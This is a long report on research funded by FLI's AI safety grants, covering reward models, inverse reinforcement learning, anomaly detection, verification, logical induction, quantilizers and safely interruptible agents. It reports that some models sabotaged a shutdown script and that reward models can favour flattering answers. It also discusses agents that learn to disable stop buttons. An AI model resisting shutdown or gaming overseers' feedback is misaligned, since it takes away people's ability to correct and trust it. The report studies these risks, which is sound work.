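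In the last test, 50 people saw someone choose the donut store twice and the café once. The program gave a 59 percent probability that this person really preferred the café, and 54 percent of the participants thought so too. An algorithm that didn't model temptation would have inferred that the person preferred donuts.

The close match between 59 and 54 is weak evidence because the figures measure different things. The first is the program's confidence and the second is a share of votes, and a group could split 54 to 46 even if every member felt certain. The vote's margin of error was 7 points, so the result is also consistent with an even split. The test does show that many people don't assume others most value what they choose most often, but it can't show that the program was right, because the walkers were imaginary and had no true preferences. Evans had promised FLI tests on real-world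 data, and the paper listed realistic settings and a better standard than human opinion as the next priorities.

The deeper difficulty is that a person may take a detour out of weakness, by mistake or because they like long walks, and more data of the same kind may not show which. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studied a setting in which people choose between two options without knowing all the facts, and their preferences show in which kind of error they try hardest to avoid. It found that preferences in this setting are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain, even if the person does not decide optimally. For example, a doctor's choices in borderline cases reveal more than her choices in obvious ones about how she weighs a missed illness against a needless treatment.

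### Christiano's absent overseer

According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (2016), Christiano was a PhD student at Berkeley when FLI recommended $50,000 for his project, "Counterfactual Human Oversight". He wanted a compromise between having a person make every decision for an AI system, which is safe but slow and expensive, and letting the system pursue a goal alone, which is efficient but dangerous when the goal is wrong.

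Christiano proposed that a system should do what its human operator would have decided if the operator had been involved. For example, an assistant might handle a thousand messages a day. Its owner reviews twenty, and the assistant uses her decisions to predict what she would have done with the other 980. Christiano noted that the system might predict wrongly and cause harm, and that some decisions might be too complex for her to judge without help.

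*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presented a method for training systems whose goals are hard to write down. A person watches two short clips of a system's behavior and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the clips that people prefer. The system then practices to earn high scores, and people compare clips of its new behavior. Dario Amodei, one of the paper's six authors, had sat on FLI's review panel.

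The reward model uses the difference between two clips' total scores to predict how likely a person is to choose one over the other. If one clip's total is 3 and the other's is 1, the predicted probability that a person will choose the first is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88 percent. When people's choices differ from the predictions, training adjusts the scores.

The paper estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of human work (under four seconds each), or roughly $36 at the American minimum wage. People can compare attempts at tasks they could not do themselves, so the method does not need a skilled demonstrator, whereas inverse reinforcement learning usually does.

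Researchers applied the method to language models by having people compare pieces of text instead of clips. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), and OpenAI researchers later used comparisons to train models to follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites both steps alongside the 2017 paper. This kind of training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, helped turn language models into today's chat assistants. Companies now often combine it with comparisons made by other AI models and with automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests.

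Reward models have the difficulties that the FLI grantees described. The formula for turning scores into probabilities treats people's errors as random, an assumption Evans and colleagues had criticized. If people systematically prefer confident or flattering answers, the reward model learns to score those answers highly. The problem Christiano worried about, decisions too complex for the overseer, also becomes more serious as models improve, because a person comparing two long technical answers may choose the more persuasive one without being able to tell which is correct.

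### The grants behind the papers

| Paper | Support named in the acknowledgements |
|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues (2015) | FLI grant 2015-144846; US Office of Naval Research; DARPA |
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) | FLI; DARPA; Berkeley Deep Drive; Center for Human-Compatible AI; Defense Sciences Office; National Science Foundation |
| *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) | FLI; Open Philanthropy and the Center for Human-Compatible AI; Berkeley Deep Drive; National Science Foundation |
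| Carey (2017) | MIRI |

Only Evans and colleagues gave the number of an FLI grant. The Berkeley papers acknowledge FLI without naming a project, but they closely match Russell's grant. In his proposal, he promised a "cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning", and FLI lists the 2016 paper among the program's results. An acknowledgement shows that the money helped pay for the work, but not that the work depended on it, and both Berkeley papers had several other funders. Evans's paper appeared within four months of the start of the grant period, so he and his co-authors had probably begun it before that period began.

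The most influential result, Christiano's 2017 method, is the hardest to credit to a grant. It resembles his FLI project, but he was at OpenAI by the time he published it, and comparing pairs of behaviors was already an established idea. The 2017 paper cites earlier work on such comparisons, as well as the Berkeley group's cooperative game.

### The theory in 2026

The Berkeley line of research continued mainly as theory. Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI took it up. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, described the center's focus as value alignment. Researchers now often call the cooperative game an "assistance game".

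*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026) analyzed a limit on what a robot can learn by watching a person. Suppose someone walks down a corridor that is the only good route to the kitchen and one of two equally good routes to the study. If the robot initially considers the two rooms equally likely destinations, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the kitchen to only two-thirds, even if the person always chooses a best route. If the corridor were the only good route to both rooms, the robot would learn nothing about which one the person wants to reach. The paper links this limit to incorrigibility, since a robot that remains unsure of the real goal may go on to pursue the wrong one.

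In the paper's solution, the human chooses actions that distinguish her goal from the alternatives, and the robot interprets them as deliberate hints. The paper gives conditions under which one round of this reasoning works as well as solving the whole game. This removes much of the computation that made the 2016 version impractical, but it still depends on people choosing their actions to teach the robot. The 2019 result on mismatched players is a reason for caution, because many users will simply pursue their goals without trying to teach.

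Training on comparisons usually produces one set of scores, and most of today's language models learn to get high ones. They do not explicitly assign a probability to each goal a user might have, so the off-switch theorem gives no assurance that they will accept correction.

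## Results: machines that notice when they are likely to fail

A system that has learned the right goal can still do harm if it misjudges its surroundings. Nine of the FLI grants paid for research on making AI reliable, secure and understandable. Several teams studied how a system could detect unfamiliar conditions and then stop or call a person. Others tried to prove in advance that certain failures could not happen.

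### Why the failures are silent

A company might train a program to tell pedestrians from road signs using photographs of sunny streets, then install it in cars that drive through snow. This change in conditions is called a distribution shift, and it might reduce the program's accuracy from 98 percent to 80. Nothing would alert the company to the drop, because it measured accuracy by comparing the program's answers with labels that people had written, and nobody labels the images a car records on the road.

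The program's own confidence is little help in predicting when it will fail. A typical classifier gives each label a score and converts the scores into probabilities. With two labels, it uses the same formula as Christiano's reward model, so a gap of 3 between the scores gives the higher-scoring label a probability of 95 percent, and a gap of 6 gives it 99.8 percent. In a simple model, the gap keeps growing as an input moves away from the boundary between the labels, so the program can be more confident about an image unlike anything in its training data than about an ordinary one. The probabilities also cover only the labels the program was given, so if those are "pedestrian" and "sign", it has to classify a horse as one of them.

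Percy Liang's FLI project at Stanford addressed this problem. In his proposal, which the Future of Life Institute published, he wrote that most systems cannot detect when their assumptions have failed. He planned to train models that would work across a range of conditions, and to test a system's assumptions while it was running so that it could switch to a safe fallback if they no longer held.

### Measuring errors without labels

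*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) showed how to estimate a model's error on new, unlabeled data. The basic idea is that if three independent sources of evidence usually agree, they are probably right.

Suppose three classifiers each look at a different part of an image and choose between two labels. Each is equally accurate on both labels. Once the true label is fixed, a mistake by one says nothing about whether the others are mistaken. On a large set of unlabeled images, the first and second classifiers agree 74 percent of the time, the first and third 66 percent, and the second and third 62 percent. Their accuracies follow from these three figures:

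1. Random guessers would agree half the time. To remove this chance agreement, double each rate and subtract 1, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24.
2. Let *c* be twice a classifier's accuracy minus 1, so that *c* is 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect classifier. Because the mistakes are independent, each number in step 1 is the product of two classifiers' values of *c*.
3. For the first classifier, *c*² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So *c* is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90 percent.
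4. The same calculation gives 80 percent for the second classifier and 70 percent for the third.

With two classifiers, there would be one equation and two unknowns, which is why the method needs three.

Statisticians had used this kind of reasoning since 1979 for answers that are either right or wrong. Steinhardt and Liang extended it to measures that also account for confidence, such as log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the true label. A model that gave the true label a 90 percent probability has a log loss of 0.11, and one that gave it 1 percent has a log loss of 4.6. Developers commonly train models to reduce log loss, so they can use the estimate to retrain a model as well as to evaluate it.

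The full method divides each input into three parts, called views, and requires a model that adds up scores from the three. It averages products of these scores over the unlabeled data, then solves for how common each label is and how strongly each view favors each label when a given label is true. The new data can be very different from the training data, as long as the views are independent given the label. The amount of data needed does not depend on the size of the model, but it grows with the number of labels, roughly as the cube in practice. Halving the estimate's error takes about four times as much data.

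Agreement alone cannot show which label is which. Classifiers that were right 10, 20 and 30 percent of the time would agree as often as the three above. Steinhardt and Liang gave the example of someone swapping the definitions of the digits 0 and 1 after training. Their method assumes the most favorable matching of labels, so it would rate a model highly even if the model had every label reversed.

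They tested it on handwritten digits. To make the views independent, they built each image from three random images of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. They trained a model on 10,000 such images and dimmed each pixel in 10,000 others according to its distance from the center. The method estimated the model's loss accurately across levels of distortion. Retraining on unlabeled images made the model worse when the distortion was small but much more robust when it was large.

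Real photographs don't come in three independent parts. If snow causes all three classifiers to make the same mistakes, they agree perfectly and the calculation gives each an accuracy of 100 percent. The method is therefore least reliable when one cause disrupts all three at once, which is common in distribution shift. Steinhardt and Liang called independence the most restrictive part of their approach, and left open whether it could work with partly dependent views. They did show that it can work when the views are linked through known kinds of variation within a label, such as different ways to write a 4.

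### Answering only when every model agrees

In *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) wanted a system that would either answer correctly or say "don't know". Their example was someone asking how many painkillers to take, where a wrong answer is much worse than none.

One program translated questions into database queries. It learned from pairs such as "area of Ohio" and a query containing the terms for *area* and *Ohio*, without being told which word produced which term. Many sets of word meanings can fit the same examples, so the program answered a new question only if all of those sets gave the same query.

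The program could still answer questions it had never seen. For example, if the training data contains "cities in Ohio", "cities in Iowa" and "area of Iowa", subtracting "cities in Iowa" from "cities in Ohio" and adding "area of Iowa" gives "area of Ohio". The same arithmetic on the three corresponding queries gives the right query, so the program doesn't need to determine whether "of" means anything. It also doesn't need to check every possible set of meanings, because Khani and colleagues proved that if two suitably random sets agree on a question, all the others do too, with probability 1.

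The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the training questions, because the adversary can only make the program say "don't know" more often. But the true set of word meanings must be among those the program considers. Real English did not meet this condition, since "largest" means longest for a river and biggest for a city. The researchers partly dealt with this by using pairs of words instead of single words.

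The researchers tested the program on GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about American geography, using 600 for training and 280 for testing. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of all questions it answers correctly.

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous prediction, terms in the query | 100% | 70% |
| Unanimous prediction, complete query | 100% | 59% |
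| Best earlier system, complete query | 91.1% | 91.1% |

On 280 questions, the earlier system would make about 25 mistakes. The unanimous program would make none, but it would pass about 115 questions to a person. Khani and colleagues cautioned that the figures were not quite comparable, partly because other systems used more hand-built features. The real questions also violated the program's assumptions, so its perfect precision on the test did not guarantee that it would make no mistakes on other questions. A program with a true error rate of 1.8 percent would still answer 165 questions in a row correctly about one time in 20.

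This test does not work directly on large language models, because so many different models fit the training data that some would disagree about almost any question. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used a looser version. They asked one model the same question several times and treated answers with different meanings as a sign that it was making things up. Their method misses errors that the model repeats every time.

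Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argued that standard tests discourage models from saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer and a blank both score zero, even a guess with a 10 percent chance of success is worth making. They proposed deducting marks for errors and telling the model about the penalty. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75 percent sure. Nine years earlier, Khani and colleagues had judged their program by a similar standard on a much easier task.

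### Preparing for the worst case

Brian Ziebart's group at the University of Illinois at Chicago also started from the idea that a system should be able to answer "I don't know". In his proposal, Ziebart pointed out that people become less certain when they move from the familiar to the unfamiliar, while standard statistical models often become more certain. He wanted a system to choose the prediction that does best on the worst data it could meet that would still match its past observations.

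Suppose a bank loses $10 on each fraudulent payment it fails to check and $1 on each honest payment it checks. In its records, 5 percent of ordinary card payments are fraudulent. Letting an ordinary card payment through costs the bank 50 cents on average and checking it costs 95 cents, so the bank lets these payments through.

Then the bank starts to accept payments from a new app, for which it has no records, so the fraud rate could be anything. If the bank checks 10 payments in every 11, chosen at random, its average cost is 91 cents a payment whether all the payments are fraudulent or none are. No other policy guarantees a lower cost. But if the app turns out to have the same 5 percent fraud rate, the bank has paid 91 cents a payment when it could have paid 50. A system that applied this reasoning to every small change would be too cautious to use.

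Ziebart's proposal assumed covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and the right answer stays the same. Someone must decide whether that assumption holds in each case. It may hold for a bank that sees more foreign payments, but it does not hold for a bank facing a new kind of fraud. The FLI list of results includes papers from his group on predicting quantities under covariate shift and on choosing among several labels.

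### Unknown unknowns

Thomas Dietterich's project at Oregon State was titled *Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation* (Etopia News, 2015). The Future of Life Institute quotes him on how it differed from earlier research. Early AI researchers worked on "known knowns", such as chess, and from the 1980s they used probabilities to handle "known unknowns". His grant was for "unknown unknowns", the parts of the world that a system's designers had not anticipated.

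Part of the plan was to extend conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one. For example, a program might label wildlife photographs as deer, fox or badger. Its developer sets aside 99 labeled photographs and scores how unusual each is for its label. The program then scores a new photograph under each possible label. If the photograph is more unusual as a fox than 97 of the 99 are for their own labels, it ranks third out of 100, and a program with a 5 percent threshold rules out "fox". As long as new photographs come from the same source as the 99, the remaining labels include the true one at least 95 percent of the time.

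If somebody moves the camera to a forest with wolves, that guarantee no longer applies. Dietterich proposed adding an anomaly detector to the score. Ideally, a wolf would then fit none of the labels, and the program could ask a person for help. For systems that act, he wanted the program to rule out unsafe plans first, then look for the most useful one. He also wanted it to monitor as many variables as possible, including ones the task did not require, because an unexpected side effect might appear in any of them.

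By 2016 his group had published a theoretical paper on how much data a detector needs to identify rare patterns. In practice, false alarms are a serious obstacle. Suppose 10 of a system's 10,000 daily inputs are truly new, and its detector catches 90 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of the ordinary inputs. It would raise about 109 alarms a day, only nine of them real, and the people checking them would soon stop paying attention. The detector can also miss dangerous inputs that look ordinary, and the unusual inputs it correctly flags are often harmless.

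Dietterich later wrote two related papers with Dan Hendrycks, a doctoral student at Berkeley, published in 2019. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* took a standard set of photographs and added 15 kinds of damage, including blur, noise and snow, each at five strengths. Newer networks were more accurate on clean photographs, but their relative robustness to damage had barely improved. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, which they wrote with Mantas Mazeika, trained networks to give low-confidence answers on a large collection of irrelevant examples, which made them better at flagging other kinds of unfamiliar input. Both papers fit Dietterich's FLI proposal well, but that does not establish that FLI paid for them.

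### Tracing errors and ruling out attacks

Two later papers from Liang's group acknowledge an FLI award. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Pang Wei Koh and Liang asked which training examples were responsible for a prediction. The obvious way to find out is to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but this is far too slow for thousands of examples. Influence functions estimate the change without retraining. For a model trained on *n* examples, removing one changes the loss on a test case by about

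(1/n) · ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(training)

Each ∇L is a gradient, which describes how the loss on one example changes with the model's parameters. H describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained model's parameters. If the car program mistakes a pedestrian for a sign, its developers can use the formula to look for mislabeled photographs that contributed to the error. The formula is an approximation, and the theory behind it fits simple models better than deep networks. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, adapted the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, which required further approximations.

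*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) dealt with deliberate attacks, in which someone changes an image so slightly that people don't notice but the network misreads it. Researchers had repeatedly proposed defenses that later attacks broke. Raghunathan and colleagues instead calculated an upper limit on the damage any attack of a given size could do, and trained the network to lower that limit. On handwritten digits, they guaranteed that an attacker who changed each pixel by at most a tenth of the brightness range could not push the error rate above 35 percent.

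An error rate of 35 percent is poor for such an easy task, and the method covered only networks with one hidden layer. The guarantee also does not apply to larger changes, such as rotating a digit. Still, it covers every attack within the limit, including ones nobody has invented, which testing cannot do.

This paper also acknowledges Open Philanthropy, which had begun to fund Liang's group directly. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017), its grant supported Liang and three graduate students. In 2018, Open Philanthropy named Aditi Raghunathan, one of Liang's students, as one of its AI Fellows.

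### Proofs about cars and code

André Platzer's group at Carnegie Mellon worked on KeYmaera X, a program that helps engineers prove that a computer-controlled machine will behave safely. These proofs have to account for both the computer's separate decisions and the machine's continuous motion.

A car traveling at 20 meters per second that can brake at 5 meters per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 meters to stop. If its controller checks the road every tenth of a second, the car may travel another 2 meters before it reacts. A controller that holds this speed must therefore start braking at least 42 meters before the point where the car must stop. An engineer can use KeYmaera X to prove that such a rule works at every speed and distance in the model, whereas a test drive covers only a few. But on ice, where the same car might brake at only 2 meters per second squared, it needs 100 meters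 to stop, and the proof no longer applies.

FLI counts major contributions to KeYmaera X among the program's software releases. Platzer and his student Nathan Fulton also published a way to produce proofs that a separate program could check, so engineers would not have to trust the software that found the proofs.

Alex Aiken's project at Stanford addressed bugs in AI software. A bug in an ordinary program often causes a crash or an obviously wrong answer, but a bug in a learning program may only make it learn a little less well, and its developers may blame the data. Aiken proposed a system that would take a probabilistic model, write a program to update the model's probabilities as new evidence came in, and prove that the program followed the laws of probability. He planned to do this for four standard algorithms, each correct in a different mathematical sense.

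FLI's list of 43 publications, which mostly covers the first year, includes none of these certified algorithms. In 2017 Daniel Selsam, Liang and David Dill at Stanford described a related system, Certigrad, whose proofs covered the calculations that train a model. Such proofs rule out mistakes in the code, which are one source of silent failure, but a correct program can still produce wrong results if its model of the world is inaccurate.

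### Safety research or ordinary machine learning?

All of these projects were arguably the kind of first step towards long-term safety that FLI's call favored, and most would also have made sense to a researcher who had never thought about advanced AI.

| Work | Why it might count as safety research | Why it might be ordinary research |
|---|---|---|
| Error estimates without labels | Developers could discover a failure before it causes an accident | Any company with unlabeled data would find them useful |
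| Unanimous prediction | The system asks for help instead of guessing | Liang had already worked on the same geography questions in 2011 |
| Worst-case prediction | It makes systems more cautious in unfamiliar conditions | Statisticians had studied covariate shift for years |
| Anomaly detection | It targets dangers that designers did not foresee | Banks and factories use it to find fraud and faulty machines |
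| Influence functions | They can help trace harmful behavior to its source in the data | They help developers debug any model |
| Certified defenses | They cover attacks nobody has tried | Small changes to pixels are a narrow kind of failure |
| Verification | Proofs cover cases that tests miss | Engineers already wanted them for cars and aircraft |

By April 2017, Open Philanthropy had become somewhat more concerned about relabelling, where researchers use the funder's terms to describe work they would have done anyway. It did not say which projects prompted this concern, and left most of them unnamed to avoid damaging anyone's reputation.

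The unanimous-prediction paper offers mixed evidence on whether the grant changed Liang's research. He had helped build the earlier system that scored 91.1 percent on GeoQuery, so he used FLI's money partly to continue research on a familiar problem, and the National Science Foundation also supported the work. But the new paper had a different aim, since a laboratory trying to beat its own record would not have accepted 59 percent recall in order to eliminate mistakes. A safety funder should hope for this kind of change, even if the grant only encouraged an interest Liang already had. Funders could look for it in advance by asking applicants how their research would differ without the grant.

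It is unclear whether this work reduces the risk from much more capable systems. Such systems will also meet conditions their designers did not expect, and a reliable way to detect this would help people intervene in time. But most of the methods look for unfamiliar inputs, disagreement or uncertainty. A capable system that pursues the wrong goal may understand its surroundings well and be justifiably confident that its plan will work, in which case these methods would not detect the problem.

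## Results: formal theory, forecasting and policy

MIRI used a $250,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute to study AI systems far more capable than any that existed. Nobody could experiment on such a system, so MIRI looked for mathematical results that might hold however engineers built one. In its proposal, MIRI compared this approach to the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived the equation for an ideal rocket in 1903, decades before spaceflight. Other grant recipients worked outside computer science, on forecasting, policy, law and ethics.

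### A market in unproved statements

MIRI's main result under the grant was about uncertainty in logic. Someone who knows exactly how a program works may still not know what it will output, because working that out takes time. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of doubt. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so by the laws of probability a perfect reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. But a real computer can't be that sure until it has calculated the digit. An AI system would have the same difficulty predicting what another program, or an improved version of itself, would do.

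*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 percent. Each day a theorem prover adds to the list of proven statements, and traders buy and sell at the market's prices.

A trader can make money here without knowing any mathematics. Suppose a share in Goldbach's conjecture costs 50 cents and a share in its negation costs 30. A trader who buys both pays 80 cents for a pair that must be worth $1. If such mispricing continues, the trader's profits have no limit. The same is true if the price of one statement keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, because the trader can buy low and sell high each time.

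A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if a computer can work out its orders in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum while its possible gains grow without limit. Losses and gains count as possible if they occur under some combination of true and false statements that the theorem prover has not yet ruled out.

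Garrabrant and colleagues proved that many good habits of reasoning follow from this one rule. Every price eventually settles, and the final prices are logically consistent. Prices also come to reflect patterns before the theorem prover can confirm them. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, for example, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. They listed 17 properties that people had wanted in such a reasoner and showed that their algorithm has 12.

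The algorithm adds one trader a day from an endless list. It gives each trader a budget, gives later traders less weight, and then looks for prices at which the whole group can gain almost nothing. Statements about the market itself could make this impossible. One example is "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents". At 40 cents it is true and therefore too cheap, and at 60 cents it is false and too expensive. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. The researchers required traders to adjust their orders gradually as prices change, which guarantees that a stable price exists.

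The result most relevant to AI safety was a proof that logical inductors have a limited form of self-trust. A system that rewrites its own program needs some reason to rely on the new version's conclusions, but Gödel's theorems prevent a formal proof system from fully proving its own reliability. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists among a logical inductor's main properties strong trust in its own reasoning.

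The algorithm is unusable in practice. It tries every efficient trading strategy by brute force, and Garrabrant and colleagues called its running time "abysmal". There is also no way to focus it on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. Most of the guarantees describe what happens eventually, and the researchers proved that no program can calculate how long that takes. If a program could calculate, for any provable statement and any price below $1, the day by which the statement's price would rise above that level for good, a computer could determine whether any statement had a proof. It would search for a proof while checking the price against the calculated days. If the statement had no proof, its price would eventually fail to be above one of the levels by the calculated day. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no computer can determine whether a proof exists for every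 statement.

Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether a small version of logical induction, with a few simple traders and a narrow subject, would work well. The AI systems that write mathematical proofs in 2026 are mostly language models, and their developers did not build them on this theory. Logical induction remains a good definition of reasoning well about unproved statements.

### Choosing at random from the best tenth

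Jessica Taylor of MIRI studied what a powerful system should do if its goal leaves something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, with no penalty for causing a crash. If it always picks the action with the highest score, it will cause a crash whenever that makes the most money. Taylor proposed a "quantilizer", which ranks a trusted set of actions by score and picks at random from a top share, such as the top 10 percent. The trusted set might be the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them.

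Suppose a company's employees are equally likely to come up with any of 10,000 plans. The plan with the highest expected profit involves fraud that would cost other people $1 million, and the rest are harmless.

| How the system chooses | Chance of fraud | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all the plans | 1 in 10,000 | $100 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 |
| At random from the top 1% | 1 in 100 | $10,000 |
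| Always the top plan | Certain | $1,000,000 |

Choosing from the top 10 percent makes any one plan at most ten times as likely as before, so expected harm can't be more than ten times that of the trusted set. For the top 1 percent, the limit is 100 times. The designer doesn't need to know which plan is harmful, or whether any is. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score.

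The limit is reassuring only if the trusted set is already very safe. If one plan in 500 would cause a disaster, the limit for the top 1 percent allows a 20 percent chance of one. The limit also weakens quickly over many decisions. If a system picks from the top 10 percent three times in a row, a particular sequence of actions can become 1,000 times as likely as it was in the trusted set. MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and depend heavily on how designers specify the trusted set.

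*Embedded Agency* (2019) compared the method to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, but asked where designers would get a distribution they could trust. Such a distribution is hardest to find for the tasks that make advanced AI attractive. If no person has ever come close to curing a disease, the best 1 percent of the things people might try probably doesn't include a cure.

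Other researchers took up the idea. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applied it to systems whose reward signal may be wrong, but left open how a system could set its own threshold for a good enough action. Google DeepMind's researchers were doubtful in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), writing that optimizing less strongly would restrict all of a system's planning and reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard. They were more positive about limiting how far ahead a system plans.

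Companies that train language models on human feedback often use a looser version of the idea, penalizing a model for moving too far from its earlier behavior. This doesn't provide Taylor's guarantee because the penalty applies to the average change, so one harmful answer can still become far more than ten times as likely.

### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

The FLI list of results also includes a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI. MIRI's announcement, *New paper: "Safely interruptible agents"* (2016), explains that a system that loses rewards whenever someone interrupts it may learn to prevent interruptions, for instance by disabling the stop button.

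In Orseau and Armstrong's example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or carry in boxes from outside, and people have to bring it in when it rains. Suppose sorting is worth 6 and carrying is worth 10, but a person sends the robot back empty-handed on half of its trips. The effect depends on how the robot learns:

- Sarsa, a standard learning method, judges a step by the action the robot actually takes next, even if a person forced it. Going outside is then worth 5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors.
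- Q-learning, another standard method, judges a step by the best action available next. Going outside is still worth 10, and the robot keeps going out.

Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if interruptions don't stop it from learning the behavior that would be best without them. They proved that Q-learning has this property and that a small change gives it to Sarsa. They extended the result to ideal learners, which no real computer could run, in any predictable environment that a computer could simulate. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains one of the conditions, which is that interruptions may become more reliable over time but must not be so frequent that the system never explores. It also extends the idea to several systems that learn together, where interrupting one can distort what the others learn.

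In the Berkeley group's off-switch game, the robot accepts shutdown because the human's decision is evidence about its goal. Orseau and Armstrong's robot, by contrast, learns nothing from being stopped. This works well if it was stopped because of rain. But if a person stops it because it is about to hit someone, it will value that action as highly as before until someone corrects the reward. A system that doesn't learn from interruptions also has no particular reason to keep the stop button working.

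Over 100 media articles covered the paper, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*. FLI can claim only part of the credit for the paper, because Orseau worked for DeepMind and FHI lists Armstrong as a fellow of an initiative named after another donor, Alexander Tamas. The proofs don't cover today's language models, which can reason about shutdown from what they have read. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their tasks.

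### How MIRI's results compared with its plan

MIRI had promised the Future of Life Institute better models of corrigible agents, a theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, and progress on cooperation between agents. It also hoped to start work on ontology identification, the problem of finding which parts of a system's model of the world correspond to the things a goal refers to.

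The work made the most progress on cooperation. Andrew Critch showed that programs that can read each other's code can cooperate after each proves that the other will too, even when the length of their proofs is limited. Players in a game can learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some weight to the strategies the others actually use. Jan Leike, Taylor and Benya Fallenstein solved the old game theory problem of finding a set of strategies large enough to include the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

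Logical induction doesn't appear by name in the proposal, though it fits under the theory of agents that are part of their world. Corrigibility was the proposal's leading example, but the FLI list includes only a forum post by Taylor on it, and nothing specifically on ontology identification. MIRI therefore changed its emphasis during the grant, and its best-known result came from that change. FLI was right not to hold MIRI to the topics it had proposed. It is harder to say whether results this abstract were worth $250,000, and Open Philanthropy later asked outside reviewers for their opinion of MIRI's work.

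MIRI has since moved away from this research. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication because it no longer expected technical work to solve alignment in time. It now campaigns for an international halt to the development of more capable AI.

### Forecasting on small budgets

AI Impacts proposed two main studies for its $49,310 grant. One compared the brain with supercomputers by estimating how quickly each can pass signals through a network. The other looked for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies. If jumps equal to several decades of progress are common, AI could advance that suddenly too, leaving people little time to prepare.

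Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts, also worked with FHI on a 2016 survey of AI researchers' predictions, which AI Impacts repeated in 2022 and 2023. In 2020, more than three years after the FLI money was due to run out, AI Impacts published its findings on sudden jumps. This was a good return on less than $50,000, although later donors paid for much of the work.

The FLI list doesn't mention AI Impacts. FLI described the list as a selection of publications, and it stops around the end of 2016, so a project's absence is very weak evidence that it produced nothing. Grantees' own reports of their work are more useful.

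By that standard, Owen Cotton-Barratt's project had produced little. He proposed a model of how much good an extra dollar would do in different kinds of AI safety research. He planned to estimate the important quantities, such as when human-level AI would arrive, and then recommend priorities to funders and governments. The report on his work lists a talk at a one-day workshop in June 2016 and some "informal models". According to the report, he had also decided that the model needed to distinguish futures in which one group gains a decisive advantage from those in which none does. He had given no estimates or recommendations by then, so funders who hoped to use his answers in 2016 could not. That may have been reasonable, since the problem turned out to be harder than he expected.

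Seth Baum's group proposed to map the ways people might build superintelligent AI, using fault trees, which engineers use to break an accident down into the events that would have to occur. For example, if there were a 50 percent chance that someone builds such a system, a 40 percent chance that its goals are then unsafe and a 50 percent chance that people then fail to contain it, the chance of disaster would be 10 percent. Anthony Barrett and Baum later published a model of this kind. The model helps people see where they disagree, but nobody had data for the probabilities, so the total is only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate it.

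### The Oxford–Cambridge center

The $1.5 million center was called the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre. Its founders had promised to formulate, analyze and test policies for governments and companies. By the end of 2016, it had a policy research fellow, Miles Brundage, and had held two workshops. One was a week-long workshop at Oxford on technical control. The other covered surveillance, international governance and ways to classify risks, and its participants also looked for weaknesses in the center's plans.

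Nick Bostrom wrote the center's main early paper, on whether AI developers should publish their work. He thought openness was mostly beneficial in the short term, but that sharing code and scientific results could make a later race closer. A developer with a small lead risks losing it by adopting safety measures that slow its work. The Future of Humanity Institute also released a paper by Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn on what a good policy for superintelligent AI should achieve. Brundage was turning a model of openness into a computer simulation.

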